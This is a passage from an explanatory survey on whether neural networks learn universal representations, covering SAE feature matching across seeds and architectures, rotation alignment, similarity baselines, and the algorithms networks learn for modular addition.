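Researchers began by matching neurons. In 2015 Yixuan Li and colleagues trained several copies of one image classifier from different random seeds and paired neurons whose activity rose and fell together on the same photographs. Only some neurons had a clear counterpart in the other copies, but groups of neurons often spanned a similar subspace in each copy even when the individual neurons differed. (A subspace is the set of points reachable by combining given directions, such as a plane in three-dimensional space.) In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 language models trained from five seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts.

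Superposition would explain the low figure, because a network can spread the same feature over its neurons differently in every run. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on two small transformers with different random seeds, and the features matched across the models much better than the neurons did.

An SAE's encoder computes each entry's strength, and its decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the entries' directions. Researchers can therefore compare two entries by their activity or direction. To compare activity, they run both models on the same text and correlate the two entries' strengths across all tokens. To compare directions, they compute the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

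Comparing directions makes sense only if both SAEs take activations from the same space. The two toy networks that differ by a rotation encode the dog along (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The cosine between these directions is 0.8, even though both give values of 5, 0 and 5 for the three photographs and so have a correlation of 1. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random rotation would leave the two dog directions nearly perpendicular. Most comparisons between different models therefore use activity, while most between SAEs trained on one model use directions.

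### Matches between architectures

Most language models are transformers, in which each token can draw directly on every earlier one. Mamba models instead pass along a running summary of the text so far. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared a transformer, Pythia-160M, with a Mamba model of similar size. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every block of both models. For each Pythia feature, they then searched all 24 Mamba SAEs for the feature whose activity correlated best with its own over a million tokens.

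The best of about 590,000 correlations will be fairly high by chance, so they repeated the search with random SAEs with the same number of entries and the same sparsity. They also compared Pythia with a copy of itself trained from another seed, and compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same copy of Pythia with each other.

| What differs between the two sides | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
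| Seed of the SAEs only | 0.806 |
| Seed of the language model | 0.725 |
| Architecture (Pythia and Mamba) | 0.681 |
| Comparison with random SAEs | below 0.2 |

More than a quarter of the Pythia features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. The average best correlation for neurons was only 0.291. Matched features tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

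The largest loss in the table comes from retraining the SAEs, which lowers the average from 1 to 0.806 even when the model is unchanged. Switching from another copy of Pythia to Mamba lowers it by only 0.044, so a shared architecture does not seem to be the main reason these features recur. Shared data could still be the main reason, because both models trained on the same collection of text, the Pile, and divide text into the same tokens.

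The kind of feature that matches best makes this a serious possibility. Wang and colleagues report that features with correlations near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a particular prefix or punctuation mark. Telling these tokens apart is useful to any model that uses the same vocabulary. More abstract features usually match less closely. In one pair, for example, both features respond to the names of books and other works, but their correlation is only 0.355. The two features may share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it.

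The universality hypothesis also covers circuits, and Wang and colleagues found a similar circuit in a transformer and a Mamba model. When a text contains A followed by B and later A again, language models tend to predict B. A transformer does this with one component that records which token came before each position and another that uses the record to find what followed A last time. Wang and colleagues replaced activity in the Mamba model one place at a time and found that it also stores A and B together and looks them up when A returns. Mamba has no attention heads, the components that do this in a transformer, and it stores the pair one token later than necessary. The two models therefore seem to use the same algorithm but carry it out with different components. However, Wang and colleagues compared only one simple circuit and did not measure how similar the two versions were.

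### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoids the matching step by learning a single dictionary for both models:

$$x^A \approx b^A + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^A, \qquad x^B \approx b^B + \sum_i a_i\, d_i^B.$$

Each entry has one strength, a, but a separate direction in each model. If an entry's direction in model B has almost no length, the feature belongs to model A alone. Universal SAEs, which Harrish Thasarathan and colleagues developed for vision models in 2025, compute the strengths from any one model's activations and use them to rebuild the activations of all the models.

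Joint training rewards the SAE for finding shared features, so some of the agreement may come from the method. For example, if one model has a feature for fur and another has a feature for dogs, both are active on many of the same photographs, and a joint dictionary could use one entry for both. Separate SAEs would show two imperfectly correlated features. Wang and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a crosscoder lists a shared abstract feature as two exclusive ones because each model responds most strongly to different examples. Because of this problem, they could not identify any feature that only Pythia or only Mamba has.

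### Two dictionaries for one model

If SAEs discovered a model's real features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only their random starting weights. They used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one pairing between two SAEs' entries, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted an entry as shared only if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

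The SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 32,768 entries, but only 30% in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries. Training more SAEs increased the share of entries with a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in an average dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some unmatched entries are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model really uses.

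Other studies give very different figures. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied how a model's features change when it is pruned, which means setting many of its weights to zero so that it takes less compute to run. They found that SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds matched on only 1.1% to 3.9% of their entries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that the average entry reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

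| Study | Model | Dictionary entries | Text used to train each SAE | Average share matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 1 billion tokens | 75% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 8 billion tokens | 42% |
| Borobia and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, unpruned | 9,216 | 1.5 million tokens | 2.7% |

All three used a cosine threshold of 0.7, so the threshold does not explain the gap. All three also used TopK SAEs, which set all but the k strongest entries for each input to zero. Their rules for choosing partners differ, and the 42% comes from the strictest rule, which also compares encoders. But Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matches whether they required one-to-one pairs or let several entries share a partner.

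Dictionary size explains some of the differences. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in larger dictionaries, where one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones, and this fits the low figure for Llama. Dictionary size can't explain the 2.7%, which comes from the smallest dictionaries in the table. Borobia and colleagues nevertheless attribute their low rates to large TopK dictionaries.

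The amount of training text is a more likely cause. Borobia and colleagues reused the same 1.5 million tokens dozens of times, and the other two studies found that SAEs agree more after training on more text. The Gemma SAEs also left 37% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 11% for the GPT-2 SAEs. The models and layers differ too, so this is only a plausible guess, but the 3% match rate is probably due more to poorly trained SAEs than to Gemma itself.

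The share of features that reappear across runs also depends on the type of SAE. An older design penalizes the total strength of the entries instead of limiting the number active to k. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of the entries in such an SAE reappeared in nearly every run, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE of about the same sparsity. But the older design explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89%, so a researcher who wants reproducible features may have to accept a less accurate description of the model. The figure of 30% shared features for Llama therefore depends on the SAE as well as the model.

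### What fails to recur

The instability of many entries matters less if those entries do little. Gerasimov and colleagues call an entry stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In their main experiment, about 52% of the entries were stable and 10% unstable. They removed some stable entries from an SAE's reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable ones to compensate for their being active less often. Removing the unstable entries hardly changed how well the SAE rebuilt the activations or how well GPT-2 predicted the next token using the rebuilt activations, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

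Stable and unstable entries also respond to different things. When a language model wrote a short explanation of each entry, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable entries and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable entries and 32.0% of those for stable ones.

Borobia and colleagues seem to contradict this. They found that removing an entry that matched well between a model and its pruned version changed the model's output by almost the same amount as removing one that matched badly. But to remove an entry, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that entry, then compared the output with that of the untouched model. The reconstruction was already poor, so its errors probably caused most of the change and would have hidden any difference between the entries. The experiment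 on GPT-2 avoids this problem by removing many entries and measuring how the damage grows.

Stable entries are active more than twice as often as unstable ones, which suggests that they may also recur because SAEs recover common features more easily. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some thousands of times as common as others. A TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and three other designs recovered only 7–9%, even though all four explained about 71% of the variance. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

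SAEs tend to recover the same features when those features are common in the data, and a feature may be common only because of what people chose to write about. Its recurrence across models therefore partly reflects its frequency, which is a version of the shared-data explanation.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more hopeful explanation for the unstable entries. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, so if twenty features all lie in one plane, SAEs from different seeds may learn different sets. They tested this on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 confined to a plane. Different SAEs recovered nearly all of the 80, but an entry for one of the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.

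In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best captured the unstable directions of one SAE, and it captured those of the other SAEs almost as well. This supports the idea that the SAEs divide a shared region in different ways, though the researchers don't claim that every unstable entry arises like this.

However, the shared region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of the full space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. For the stable entries, the figure is about 80%. GPT-2's activations also vary much more in some directions than in others, so we would expect any dictionary fitted to them to concentrate in the same directions. Finding the same few planes in every run would be stronger evidence.

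### Dictionaries that are partly random

Researchers often support a match by noting that people can interpret the matched feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested this evidence by training SAEs with some parts fixed at random. In the mildest version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. A language model then described what activated each feature, and another used the description to predict which new passages would activate it. These predictions were right 87% of the time for the restricted SAEs and 90% for fully trained ones.

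The restricted SAEs also did about as well on two other common tests. They detected concepts, such as the topic of a news story, from a single entry with an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.72. On a test of whether changing entries can edit one fact without disturbing others, they scored 0.73, against 0.72.

These restricted SAEs are less random than they sound. Let r be an entry's random starting direction and f the direction of a real feature, perpendicular to r. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f is within the limit but has a cosine of 0.6 with f. The entry can therefore learn a good deal about the feature, and its encoder, which is not restricted, can learn even more. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder directions completely, the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. When they fixed the encoder instead, it fell to 0.60, and only about 30% of the entries had interpretability scores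 above 0.7. So training matters, but the usual tests can't show that an SAE has found the right directions.

Recurrence does better on a similar check, in which Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Some entries still had high interpretability scores, but hardly any reappeared from one SAE to the next. An entry that recurs is therefore evidence of structure the model learned in training, and its interpretability adds little to that evidence. The control does not show whether the structure came from the world or from a peculiarity of the training text.

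The arithmetic above also shows that matching by direction can miss shared features and match unrelated ones. Suppose two SAEs learn the same feature f from unrelated starting directions, r and s, and end up with 0.8r + 0.6f and 0.8s + 0.6f. The cosine between these directions is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold, so they would count as different features. If two entries instead start from the same direction, learn unrelated features, and each keep a cosine of 0.9 with the start, their cosine is about 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and they would count as a match. Korznikov and colleagues observed that the directions in ordinary SAEs also tend to stay near where they began, so this could happen in practice.

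A shared starting point may explain one of the highest match rates in the literature. Borobia and colleagues matched 50–80% of SAE entries between a model and its lightly pruned version. They concluded that the features had survived pruning, since SAEs from different seeds matched on only about 3% of entries. But they used the seed 0 SAE for both models. If that seed gave the two SAEs the same starting directions, many entries could match simply because they had not moved far during training.

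Their most surprising result also suggests that features match because of a common start. After they pruned the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3, 76% of the rarest fifth of features still had a match, but only 15% of the most common fifth did. A rarely active feature gets little training, so it would stay closest to its starting values. When Paulo and Belrose compared different seeds, which have no common start, the rarest features were the least likely to match. Repeating the pruning comparison with a different seed on each side would show whether the common start explains the result.

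The same caution applies to Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from its makers that all of these SAEs started from the same random seed, which may have inflated published matches between neighboring layers.

### Features, subspaces or relations

Between two different models, there is no reason for a feature to keep its direction. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied this with nine copies of Pythia-70m that differ in seed. An SAE trained on one copy failed on the others. Its explained variance was negative in most layers, which means that it did worse than always guessing the average activation. McCann then looked for the rotation R that brings the two models' activations on the same text as close together as possible:

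$$R = \arg\min_{O}\; \lVert A_2\,O - A_1 \rVert,$$

where the rows of A₁ and A₂ are the activation vectors of the two models and O ranges over all rotations and reflections. After rotating the second model's activations, the first model's SAE explained 85–99% of their variance, with no further training.

The rotations looked random. A random rotation of a 512-dimensional space lies at a distance of about √(2 × 512) = 32 from the identity matrix, and the average here was 31.99. Training evidently gives the models a common arrangement of activations but not common axes, as in the toy networks.

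McCann concludes that features are universal up to a rotation, but the recovery in explained variance is weak evidence for that. In a smaller transformer trained to match brackets, McCann gave an SAE random noise that had the same mean and covariances as the real activations but contained no features, and the SAE explained 94–98% of the noise's variance. Rotating one model's activations to fit another's also aligns their covariances, so we should expect a high score even if few individual features match. In a summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal* (2026), McCann says that a pair of much larger models in which rotation did not improve the reconstruction would refute the account. That test is too easy to pass, because aligning the covariances should improve the reconstruction whether or not individual features match.

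A better test is whether the same SAE entry is active on the same tokens in both models. The average correlation in Pythia was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 afterwards. So the rotation recovers a meaningful part of the agreement between individual features, but much disagreement remains.

McCann also reports that nearly all the entries in one copy's SAE have a similar decoder direction in another's, with an average best cosine above 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, because the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions should have a cosine of only about 0.16. The higher figure could arise if the SAEs were initialized with the same directions, but McCann does not say whether they were.

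If models differ by a rotation, which preserves angles and distances, we should look for the same relations among features in each. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* for several pairs of language models, including two sizes of Gemma 2. They paired features by their activity and then tested whether features that are close together in one model's dictionary are also close together in the other's. In the middle layers, the two arrangements were much more alike than when features were paired at random. Groups of features with a common subject, such as emotions, were also arranged similarly.

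However, Lan and colleagues dropped features that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept a pair only if the two features shared a word among their five most activating tokens. They report that dropping the punctuation features raised the scores considerably. The result therefore holds for features that already match fairly well, and is little evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Most of the models also came in pairs from the same developer, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so they are not very independent.

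Relations among features are the most promising of the three candidates for what recurs across models. Single features do recur, but mainly when they are common and simple, and the number of matches depends heavily on the SAE. Subspaces recur more reliably, but the ones researchers have compared are so large that this is not very surprising. Relations do not depend on a model's axes, and they can be specific enough that their recurrence would be surprising. They are also what a structural realist would expect to be preserved. The evidence that they recur is still thin and comes from selected features in closely related models.

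The clearest examples involve only a few features at a time. Lan and colleagues cite earlier work that found the months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which come from different developers. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent whole numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines a steady increase with cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

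A circle of months or a helix of numbers is much harder to dismiss as an accident of one SAE than a single matched direction, but it is less clear what these shapes are evidence of. The months form a circle partly because the seasons repeat and partly because people divided the year into twelve and wrote about it that way. The steady increase along the helix reflects the order of the numbers, which is the same in any notation. The cycles of 10 and 100 probably come from the decimal system, since nothing about quantities favors ten. Models trained on text with numbers in base 12 should keep the increase and, if this is right, have cycles of 12 and 144 instead.

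## Experiments that vary data, architecture and objective

To separate the possible causes of similarity, researchers train their own networks and vary the data, architecture or objective one at a time. Most of these experiments use small networks because training large ones dozens of times would cost too much.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has the same layers and connections as a trained one, but its weights are random. Any measured similarity between two untrained networks must therefore come from their architectures, the inputs or the metric used to compare them.

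Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 trained language models from eight families with randomly initialized versions of the same models. They gave every model the same 800 questions, 200 each from tests of school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and recorded the model's activity at the last token of each question. They then computed CKA for all 91 pairs of trained models and did the same for the untrained versions. The average was 0.864 for the untrained models and 0.612 for the trained ones. The overlap between models in each question's five nearest neighbors was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

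Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from the transformer design, and that training makes the models less similar. They interpret the remaining similarity as a product of shared architecture and data statistics, not as evidence of a common model of reality.

Part of the gap in CKA may be an artifact, because even unrelated layers score high when they have more neurons than there are inputs. Two unrelated layers of 3,000 independent neurons, a typical width for models of this size, would score about 0.79 on 800 questions. If the neurons in trained models vary less independently, their baseline is lower, and CKA could fall during training even if the models' real similarity did not. Neighbor overlap doesn't have this problem, because unrelated models would share only about 0.6% of their neighbors, so the untrained models do arrange the questions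 alike.

The likely reason is that they all preserve the wording. An untrained transformer turns each word into a random vector and mixes the vectors of earlier words into the last position. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so if we represent each sentence as the sum of one unit vector per word, the inner product of two sentences is roughly the number of words they share. It is about 3 for "Tom has three apples" and "Tom has three cousins", and about 0 for "Tom has three apples" and "Ann owns some pears". This is true in every untrained network, whatever its random vectors are. A trained network might instead place the sentence about apples closer to the one about pears.

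So we can't treat the untrained score as a floor and subtract it from the trained one. Training can replace similarity based on wording with similarity based on meaning, and the total can fall even if the models learned everything they now share. The 0.612 could be mostly learned similarity or mostly similarity left over from before training. To find out, one could remove the part of each kernel that the wording predicts. Usama and Chang cite work on correcting for the similarity of the inputs but don't apply that correction here. Their result doesn't contradict the PRH, which is about how stronger trained models compare with weaker ones.

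Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the PRH. Among trained models, CKA was 0.897 on questions that at most 4 of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 on questions that at least 10 did. If models became alike by representing the world accurately, we would expect CKA to be higher on the questions that more models answered correctly, but this happened only in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that when a question is too hard, a model's attention spreads thinly over the whole text and the resulting activity depends little on which model it is, in which case the similarity would again reflect the wording.

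Architecture seems to matter less for individual features. Pythia's features matched Mamba's almost as well as they matched those of another copy of Pythia, and hardly any sparse autoencoder (SAE) features recurred in a GPT-2 with random weights.

### Separate training data

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on datasets of the same size, and varied the share of examples the two datasets had in common from none to all. The networks were image classifiers, small language models and image autoencoders. CKA between the paired networks rose with the overlap in nearly every case, even on kinds of images and text that neither network had trained on.

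Shared examples therefore cause some of the similarity. But even the pairs with no examples in common were trained on data from the same collection, and the experiment doesn't test the effect of that shared source. If one photographer had taken every picture in the collection, for example, both halves would reflect that photographer's habits.

Other experiments also changed the source of the training data. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison by Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi, who found similar representations in networks trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of scenes. Training on different languages is a bigger change. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes 2018 work by Guillaume Lample and colleagues, who showed that a rotation can align word vectors learned from different languages. For example, the English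 and Spanish vectors for dog, cat and car would be quite different, but the three vectors in each language would form roughly the same triangle.

Texts in two languages need not share a single sentence, so this agreement can't come from memorized passages. It could still come from similarities between the writers, since Spanish and English speakers have the same kind of body, keep the same pets and write about many of the same subjects. When researchers also change the modality, by comparing language models with vision models, the remaining agreement is coarse.

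Sharing data doesn't guarantee similar representations either. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, starting each pair from identical weights. One network learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but CKA between them averaged only 0.86. In a longer run with five pairs, it was 0.81 after 50,000 further updates, so the effect of the initial training order had not faded. Judging how low these numbers are would require the CKA between networks trained in the same order from different seeds.

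In one experiment in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), researchers retrained an image classifier with a two-dimensional final representation, without deliberately changing anything between runs, even the order of the training data. Images of the same class formed clusters, and trucks consistently ended up next to automobiles, but some other clusters changed places from run to run. Equally accurate classifiers could therefore have very different representations. The arrangement may have been partly arbitrary because two dimensions leave little room to place every class near all the classes it resembles. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

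### Changing what the networks learn to do

Li, Vu and colleagues varied how much two networks' tasks overlapped while keeping the images the same. They made 800,000 pictures that each contain a colored shape and a digit. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, each learned two attributes, one of which they shared. At the highest level, both learned shape, digit and color. CKA between the two networks rose from each level to the next.

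However, the tasks also became more detailed, going from 8 or 10 classes at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. A network that has to distinguish 800 combinations must preserve nearly everything that varies in the pictures, so two such networks might have similar representations even without a shared task. Two networks that both learn only the shape would be a useful control, since they would share a task but have only 8 classes.

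A different experiment by the same group showed that more shared training doesn't always mean more similar representations, at least as measured by CKA. The group trained two classifiers on different selections of classes from one image collection, so both the data and the task differed. For two of the three collections, CKA on test images from the same collection was higher when the classifiers shared fewer classes.

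Researchers can look for the effect of the objective among large pretrained models only by sorting the models into groups. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2024) did this for 64 vision models and 23 image collections in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*. They computed CKA for every pair of models on each collection, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one collection, such as flowers, were also most alike on another, such as medical images. The correlation between the CKA values on two collections averaged 0.76 over all pairs of collections.

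This consistency depended mainly on the objective. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lowest when one model had learned from labels and the other from captions. Architecture made little difference. Models trained on captions were the most similar to each other, though. Self-supervised models were less alike, but the pattern of similarities among them stayed the same from one collection to the next.

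The groups also differ in their training data. Only the caption-trained models had used the very largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, had learned from labels. Some effects attributed to the objective may therefore come from the data. The results also bear on the idea that difficult tasks have few solutions. Many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations on ImageNet, while accurate models always had fairly similar representations on datasets limited to one kind of thing. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs offer more clues to what is in them, such as the background, and so allow more ways to succeed.

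A world model predicts what an agent will observe after it acts. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models for five simulated environments, including a maze and one in which the agent has to move a rope. Each model had a frozen vision network that turned images into vectors, and a small transformer that learned to predict the next vectors from earlier ones and the agent's actions. They changed only the vision network, then measured how many nearest neighbors the transformers had in common.

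Vision networks with different training already agreed to some extent. After one pass through the training data, the transformers usually agreed less than the vision networks that fed them. By the tenth pass, agreement had often risen again, most clearly for transformers whose vision networks were also transformers. Agreement didn't rise steadily when training continued to about 50 passes. The dip and recovery suggest that the transformers had not simply passed on a similarity in their inputs. Each transformer was also trained to predict the vectors of its own vision network, so they did not all share one target.

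The transformers' similarity can't be attributed to the objective alone, because they also shared a design and trained on the same recorded episodes. Isolating the objective's effect would require training them on those episodes with a different objective and checking whether they still became alike. The role of architecture is also unclear. World models based on ResNet, a convolutional network, were less similar to the rest, but they were often bad at the task as well. In an environment where the agent pushes a block, the ResNet version succeeded 26% of the time and the reference model 90%, so the ResNet version may have differed because it had learned less.

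### One map and seven kinds of question

If structure in the world causes recurrence, networks should become alike when their data share only that structure. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, came close to testing this with a world small enough to control completely, the coordinates of 5,075 real cities. Small transformers are trained on questions and answers about numbered cities, but never on the coordinates themselves. There are seven kinds of question, such as the distance between city 865 and city 4879, the area of a triangle of cities, or whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others.

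Transformers trained on a single kind of question arranged the cities very differently depending on the kind. Distance questions produced thread-like strands, and angle questions produced a curved sheet. The similarity between two such networks, measured by CKA, was low and varied with the seed. But when each network learned two or three kinds of question, CKA in the later layers rose to about 0.85, even between networks with no kind in common. In a network that learned all seven kinds, the main directions of variation showed a recognizable map of the world.

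This is the best evidence so far that structure behind the data can make representations alike. The two networks were trained on entirely different forms of question based on the same coordinates. The result also supports Huh and colleagues' suggestion that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Networks trained only on the questions about crossing lines could not learn them, and Park left those networks out of the average. Networks trained on just one of the other six kinds answered accurately, so a failure to learn does not explain their differences.

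But the networks had the same architecture, and Park chose tasks that depend only on the coordinates. A photograph depends on the objects in front of the camera, but also on the lens and on what the photographer thought worth keeping, so agreement between networks trained on photographs doesn't single out one of these as the common cause.

The networks also used the map in a less unified way than the picture suggests. Park took the network that had learned all seven tasks and taught it about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one kind of question at a time. Training on angle questions let it answer other kinds of question about the new cities too, but after training on distance questions it could answer only distance questions. If the network used a single map for every task, learning a city's location from its distances should have been enough for it to answer the other kinds as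 well.

### A task with a known answer

Researchers can work out exactly how a small network solves modular addition, or clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 8 + 5 is 1), so they can compare networks' algorithms as well as their similarity scores. The usual solution is called "Fourier" because it represents numbers by sines and cosines.

1. Place each number on a circle, 30 degrees per hour. The 8 is at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866), and the 5 is at 150 degrees, with coordinates (−0.866, 0.5).
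2. Add the angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta = 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta = 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5.$$

3. Compare the result, which is the point at 30 degrees, with the point for each possible answer by taking inner products. The answer 1 scores 1, its neighbors 0 and 2 score 0.866, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

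The neighbors' scores are too close to the right answer's, so networks use several circles. On a second circle with 150 degrees per hour, the right answer again scores 1, but its neighbors score −0.866. Adding the two circles' scores gives the right answer 2 and the best wrong answers, 3 and 11, only 1. A circle's frequency is the number of times the numbers go around it, which is 1 for the first circle and 5 for the second.

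Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized this solution to other groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network assigns a matrix to each operation so that combining two operations corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(M_a M_b M_c^{-1}\right),$$

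where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is what we get by combining a and b. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is twice the cosine in step 3.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with two architectures on seven groups, using four seeds each, and found the same algorithm every time. It represents group elements as matrices and multiplies them. When the researchers deleted the main set of matrix products from one network, its loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. But a group usually has several suitable sets of matrices, and the choice varied with the seed. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share a method but not the particular features that carry it out.

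A similarity score could miss this shared method completely. A clock with 113 hours has 56 different frequencies. If two networks each use five of them with equal weight, the CKA between their representations of the numbers is the fraction of those five that they share. If they share none, the CKA is 0, although both networks solve the same problem with the same algorithm.

Wider networks may learn every useful feature rather than a subset. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the 512 neurons of a network trained to add on a 23-hour clock covered all 11 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same for a related family of groups, with each frequency about equally common. When two networks have room for every useful feature, they will share features because neither leaves any out. This fits the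 finding that wider classifiers have more similar representations.

Researchers disagree about whether all these networks use one algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the procedure above the clock and described a second one, the pizza, in networks with a simplified form of attention. The pizza averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 8 and 5, the average is (−0.683, −0.183), at 195 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 390 degrees, equivalent to 30, which again means 1. But the average is only 0.707 from the center, so the right answer scores 0.707 instead of 1. For 8 and 2, which are opposite each other, the average is the center and has no direction, so the network has to rely on other circles for such pairs.

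Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in one such network and checked which formula better fitted the network's outputs. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock formula 75%. They concluded that a small change in architecture can lead to a different algorithm, even with the same training data.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network from that project and examined groups of neurons with the same frequency. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc like the pizza's, and two directions explained over 99% of the variance. When they trained hundreds of new networks, the two architectures were again almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't occur in practice. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja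 and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, likewise argue that both kinds of network carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders.

In a simpler network that received the two numbers side by side, the neurons kept both angles separate, so the inputs formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut, rather than a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family of solutions, because adding the two points turns the torus into the disc. But the addition loses information, since it sends every pair of opposite points to the center of the disc. With one frequency, CKA between an ideal torus and an ideal disc is about 0.71.

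Whether we call these one algorithm depends on how much detail we require, and we risk describing the solutions so loosely that they all become the same. Structural realists face this problem when they find common structure in the phlogiston and oxygen theories. In these networks, the shared part is specific enough to test, because one can look for sines and cosines in the weights and they could have been absent.

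The optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into changes of the weights, can also make networks alike. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer to add numbers on a 31-hour clock. With Adam, a standard optimizer, the first hidden layer effectively used about 154 neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron an error signal of the same size, it used about 254. The data and starting weights were the same, the networks still used the Fourier algorithm, and test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%. The number of neurons used varied little across seeds, so someone who had only seen networks trained with Adam might have attributed the figure of 154 to addition itself rather than to the optimizer.

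The Fourier solution itself recurs across seeds, architectures and optimizers because of how addition works, not because of choices people made in producing the data, as could happen with photographs or text. But the complete table for addition modulo 31 has only 961 entries, and it contains everything there is to learn about the task, so this case can't separate learning a dataset from learning the world.

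### Brains and models of matter

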